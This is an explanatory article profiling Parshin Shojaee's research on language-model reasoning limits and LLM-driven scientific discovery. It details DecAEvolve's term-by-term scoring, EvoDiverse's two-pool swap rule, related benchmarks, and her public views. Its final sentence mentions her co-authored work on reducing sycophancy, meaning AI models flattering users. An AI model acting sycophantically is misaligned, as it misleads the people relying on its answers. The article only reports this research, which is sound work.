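Newer models still fail suddenly as puzzles get larger, though the sizes at which the 2025 models failed are out of date. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped sharply, often by more than half, at a size that depended on the puzzle. The researchers take the sudden drop as a sign that the models rely on shortcuts. This doesn't follow, because under their own formula for accumulating errors, even a small, constant error rate causes a sudden drop if solutions get long quickly as puzzles grow.

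Much simpler tasks can show the same pattern. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models counted items in a list. One leading model was almost always exactly right up to 317 items, then failed within a narrow range. The same kind of drop appeared in all 294 sets of measurements. The study also tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median improvement in how far a model could count was zero. The advantage that the Apple paper found for reasoning models on medium puzzles therefore doesn't extend to every task.

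The fall in reasoning length now looks less general. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro solved the paper's Blocks World problems and that the model's reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. Giving up has also become less common. In the tests by Igbinedion and colleagues, it caused 73.4 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 10.7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, though the share was still 41.6 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Most of the newer models' failures were instead mistakes in the solution.

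## What did her later work conclude, and what are her public views?

In her dissertation, *Steps Toward Open-ended Reasoning and Discovery with Language Models*, Shojaee examines whether language models can take part in scientific discovery or only recover what people already know. She concludes in the abstract that "LLMs can actually become effective engines of discovery" if they have systematic search, rigorous evaluation, a way to adapt to new problems and a way to keep exploring different ideas.

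Each condition comes from one of four studies. LLM-SR covers search and LLM-SRBench covers evaluation. The other two, DecAEvolve and EvoDiverse, appeared at ICML in 2026 and are attempts to fix weaknesses in methods like LLM-SR. The abstract does not list *The Illusion of Thinking* among the four, so it was apparently separate from her doctorate.

### DecAEvolve: scoring each term

LLM-SR gives each equation a single score, which doesn't show which parts are useful, and its language model stays the same throughout the search, no matter how many equations fail. *DecAEvolve* (Behzadifar, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limitations. Shojaee shares first authorship with Pouya Behzadifar of Sharif University of Technology and Sanchit Kabra of Virginia Tech.

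DecAEvolve splits an equation into its added and subtracted terms. It removes one term, refits the remaining constants and measures how far the score falls. The score is exp(−MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error, so a perfect fit scores 1 and a very bad one scores close to 0.

The refitting matters, as the earlier oscillator example shows. The true acceleration was −4*x* − 0.5*v*³, and there were four measurements. Suppose the language model proposes this equation:

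```python
params[0]*x + params[1]*v + params[2]*v*abs(v)
```

The equation fits all four measurements exactly with the constants −4, 1 and −1.5, and scores 1. Removing the `x` term lowers the score to almost 0, so that term contributes about 1. Removing `v*abs(v)` lowers it to 0.64, so that term contributes 0.36. If DecAEvolve removes `v`, the optimiser moves the last constant from −1.5 to −0.97 and the score is still 0.94, so `v` contributes only 0.06. Without refitting, the score would have dropped to 0.29, and `v` would have looked essential even though it is nearly redundant.

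DecAEvolve does the same for pairs of terms. It adds the results to the program as comments, which the language model receives when a later prompt includes that program.

The second change is to train the model separately on each scientific problem before the main search begins. For each prompt, the model writes 64 equations, and reinforcement learning makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model is trained only on prompts built from earlier equations and the scores of the equations it writes, not on the measurements themselves. As in PPOCoder, a penalty limits how far the trained model moves from the original. After training, the weights stay fixed while the evolutionary search continues.

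Behzadifar and colleagues tested this on the four original LLM-SR problems with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The table gives the normalised out-of-distribution error for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest Qwen model tested, averaged over five runs.

| Problem | LLM-SR | DecAEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation 1 | 0.0017 | 0.000015 |
| Oscillation 2 | 0.0011 | 0.000016 |
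| *E. coli* growth | 0.1285 | 0.0012 |
| Aluminium | 0.1851 | 0.0322 |

The errors on the first and third problems fell by a factor of more than 100. In the paper's abstract, the claimed reduction is up to tenfold, while on the project page by Behzadifar and colleagues it is up to a hundredfold on out-of-distribution data, which matches the table better. Smaller models improved less reliably. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the error on bacterial growth only fell from 0.948 to 0.921. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached an error of 0.0358 on the aluminium data, better than LLM-SR's 0.0516 with the much larger GPT-3.5.

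SINDy, an older program that builds equations from a fixed list of possible terms, did best on one problem, Oscillation 2. Its error there was about 10⁻⁸, probably because its list suited that system, but on the aluminium data its error was 3.5 × 10¹⁵.

The comparison with LLM-SR may have favored DecAEvolve. Both methods had 3,000 model calls per problem, but DecAEvolve's training curves run to as many as 300 steps. The published batch settings give 64 equations per step on one processor, so 300 steps would produce 19,200 equations. These extra attempts are a concern because Li found that independent attempts can do as well as feedback. However, the term-by-term comments also improved on LLM-SR without any training, so extra computation on training can't explain the whole gain.

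### EvoDiverse: swapping between two pools

An evolutionary search can also settle too early, as its pool fills with near-copies of a few early successes. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, Shojaee and her co-authors argue that scientists do better with several good but different hypotheses, because a computer's score is only a rough guide to what will work in the laboratory. Shojaee shares first authorship with Haorui Wang of Georgia Tech and Kazem Meidani.

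Their method, EvoDiverse, runs a cautious "cold" pool and an exploratory "hot" pool. Each candidate *x* has a loss *h*(*x*), where lower is better, and its chance of selection is proportional to exp(−*βh*(*x*)). The cold pool has the larger *β*, so it favours good candidates more strongly. Given two candidates with losses of 0.5 and 0.9, a pool with *β* = 2 selects the better one 69 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a pool with *β* = 1.

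The hot pool is useful only if its discoveries reach the cold one. Simply moving candidates across works badly, because the cold pool soon discards most of the newcomers, while strong candidates from the cold pool take over the hot one. EvoDiverse instead proposes to swap a cold candidate *x*₁ with a hot candidate *x*₂, and accepts with probability

*A* = min{1, exp[−*ξ*(*β*₁ − *β*₂)(*h*(*x*₂) − *h*(*x*₁))]}.

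Here *β*₁ belongs to the cold pool and *β*₂ to the hot one. Suppose *ξ* = 1, *β*₁ = 2 and *β*₂ = 1. If the cold candidate has a loss of 0.5 and the hot one 0.9, the swap probability is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. If the hot candidate's loss were 0.3, the exponent would be positive and the swap would always happen.

The constant *ξ* controls how strict the rule is. With *ξ* = 2, the first swap would have only a 0.45 probability of being accepted. EvoDiverse adjusts *ξ* as it runs, with a target of accepting roughly 30 to 50 per cent of proposed swaps.

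The rule comes from parallel tempering, a method for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution, where it has a mathematical guarantee. In EvoDiverse it is an approximation, because nobody knows exactly what distribution a language model's proposals follow.

The team compared EvoDiverse with other search methods on equations, molecules and a geometry problem. For equations, they used LLM-SRBench with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, and allowed 1,000 evaluations per run. In the table, accuracy is the best score for predicting within 10 per cent of the true values, and diversity measures how much the programs differ. The baseline is a version of LLM-SR.

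| Field | Accuracy, LLM-SR | Accuracy, EvoDiverse | Diversity, LLM-SR | Diversity, EvoDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 28.3% | 40.8% | 0.287 | 0.305 |
| Biology | 10.4% | 21.2% | 0.255 | 0.290 |
| Chemistry | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0.265 | 0.284 |
| Materials science | 69.9% | 80.3% | 0.215 | 0.223 |

Diversity increased by only about 4 to 14 per cent, though the paper calls it "substantially higher". The gains in accuracy are more impressive, but they are in numerical fit, not in the form of the equation.

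EvoDiverse also searched for molecules that a scoring program predicted would block one of two proteins, JNK3 or GSK3β, with up to 10,000 evaluations for each. On JNK3, its ten best distinct molecules had an average score of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for a standard evolutionary search, and it ended with about 90 distinct candidates, compared with about 50. On GSK3β, it matched the standard search at 0.82, but two separate pools with no exchange between them scored higher, at 0.85.

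The geometry problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. EvoDiverse reached 2.546 in 1,000 evaluations, while a standard search reached 2.499. Two pools that exchanged candidates freely reached 2.425, and two with no exchange reached 2.411. In this test at least, the swap rule mattered more than having a second pool.

A second pool leaves fewer evaluations for the first, because the two must share the same total. The molecules still need laboratory tests to show whether the added variety is useful.

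### Two broader papers on AI in science

The dissertation's emphasis on testing and search goes back to *Towards Scientific Discovery with Generative AI* (Reddy and Shojaee, 2024), a paper she wrote with her supervisor. They argue that AI systems can help with separate parts of research, such as reading papers or designing experiments, but cannot yet carry out the whole process over a long period.

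Reddy and Shojaee's first concern is measurement. They propose simulated sciences whose laws researchers can change, to prevent models from relying on recall. LLM-SRBench, which came out the following year, partly does this with its invented terms. They also want tests to measure how new a hypothesis is, how well it predicts unfamiliar data and whether it agrees with established science, and they want experts in each field to help judge.

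More ambitiously, they also call for AI agents that revise their hypotheses over many rounds of experiments, for models that combine text with images, measurements and other data, and for systems that can derive a law mathematically as well as fit it to observations. None of the dissertation's four studies attempts the last of these.

Reddy and Shojaee write that fully autonomous AI scientists "may still be far off" but expect useful assistants sooner. They made that forecast in December 2024, before the release of the main reasoning models Shojaee tested at Apple.

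A year later she contributed to a much larger study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced 1,125 questions based on real research in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The best models scored between 0.60 and 0.75 on these questions, depending on the field, while GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used test of general science questions.

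The team also reports diminishing returns from extra reasoning. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high hardly changed its scores in three fields, but increased its chemistry score from 0.53 to 0.60. The plateau is therefore less uniform than the summary suggests, and it was observed in models from 2025.

In eight longer projects, models proposed hypotheses, received results from a simulator or scoring program, and tried again. How well models answered questions did not always match how well they did research. No model did well on questions about certain metal compounds, yet three models found the best of 1.37 million such compounds within 100 suggestions. Models that answered chemistry questions well struggled to plan multi-step routes for making a molecule, and the older GPT-4o did best at this.

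Shojaee carried out the study's equation discovery project, which found a clear advantage for some reasoning models a few months after *The Illusion of Thinking*. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, had lower errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5's non-reasoning chat version. PySR, the conventional program, did much worse than the language models, especially on out-of-distribution data.

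Song and colleagues conclude that current models are "distant to general scientific 'superintelligence'" but already show promise in many kinds of projects. The paper has more than 50 authors, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks.

### Is she a sceptic about AI?

Shojaee's dissertation and website are the most direct evidence of her own views. On the website, she describes her interest in how language models reason and adapt, and in how researchers can use these abilities for "scientific and open-ended discovery". She adds that she does this "while studying their current limitations", so she describes finding the limits as part of making the models useful.

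She also lists the Women in AI Research podcast among the places that have featured her research, but it is unclear whether she gave an interview. The podcast's *All Episodes* page lists other guests for the first twelve episodes, from March to October 2025, and its Apple Podcasts listing shows other guests from then until February 2026. A streaming service's page shows 30 episodes, more than those two lists include, so there may be one with her.

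Her joint papers are mostly optimistic about discovery. The plain-language summary of *DecAEvolve* describes the method as bringing AI "closer to acting like a scientific assistant". The Apple paper is more critical, but it has six authors, and nothing public shows who chose the wording of its title and conclusions.

Some commentators, including Marcus, went further than any of these papers. In the podcast episode *AI, Reasoning or Rambling?*, the hosts of muckrAIkers used the phrase "illusion of thinking" while redefining AI reasoning as "mere rambling", and called current systems "surprisingly useful autocorrects". Shojaee's own statements include neither description, and the second is hard to reconcile with her dissertation about using language models to make discoveries.

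Shojaee is sceptical about test scores. Her dissertation, LLM-SRBench and the paper with Reddy all warn that a model can score well by remembering. She is more optimistic about what language models might achieve, and has spent most of her research career trying to make them better at discovery. But her optimism depends on outside checks. In all her discovery methods, a program outside the language model tests the equations against data and selects which ones to keep. Someone could accept everything in her dissertation and still doubt that a language model working alone would discover much.

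### AI risk, safety and regulation

Shojaee has no known public statements on AI risk, safety or regulation.

A few passages in her joint papers touch on the risks of AI or its effects on society. Song and colleagues write that researchers should not overlook the safety risks of increasingly capable biological AI, but that is one sentence in a paper with dozens of authors, and her part concerned equations. DecAEvolve and EvoDiverse each include a brief impact statement about a single method. DecAEvolve identifies no specific ethical concerns beyond those common to scientific AI tools, and EvoDiverse mentions possible effects on society but adds that none needs specific discussion.

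She has also co-written a paper on reducing sycophancy, a problem that many safety researchers study. That shows an interest in making models more reliable, but it is not evidence of her views on the wider dangers of AI or how governments should respond to them.
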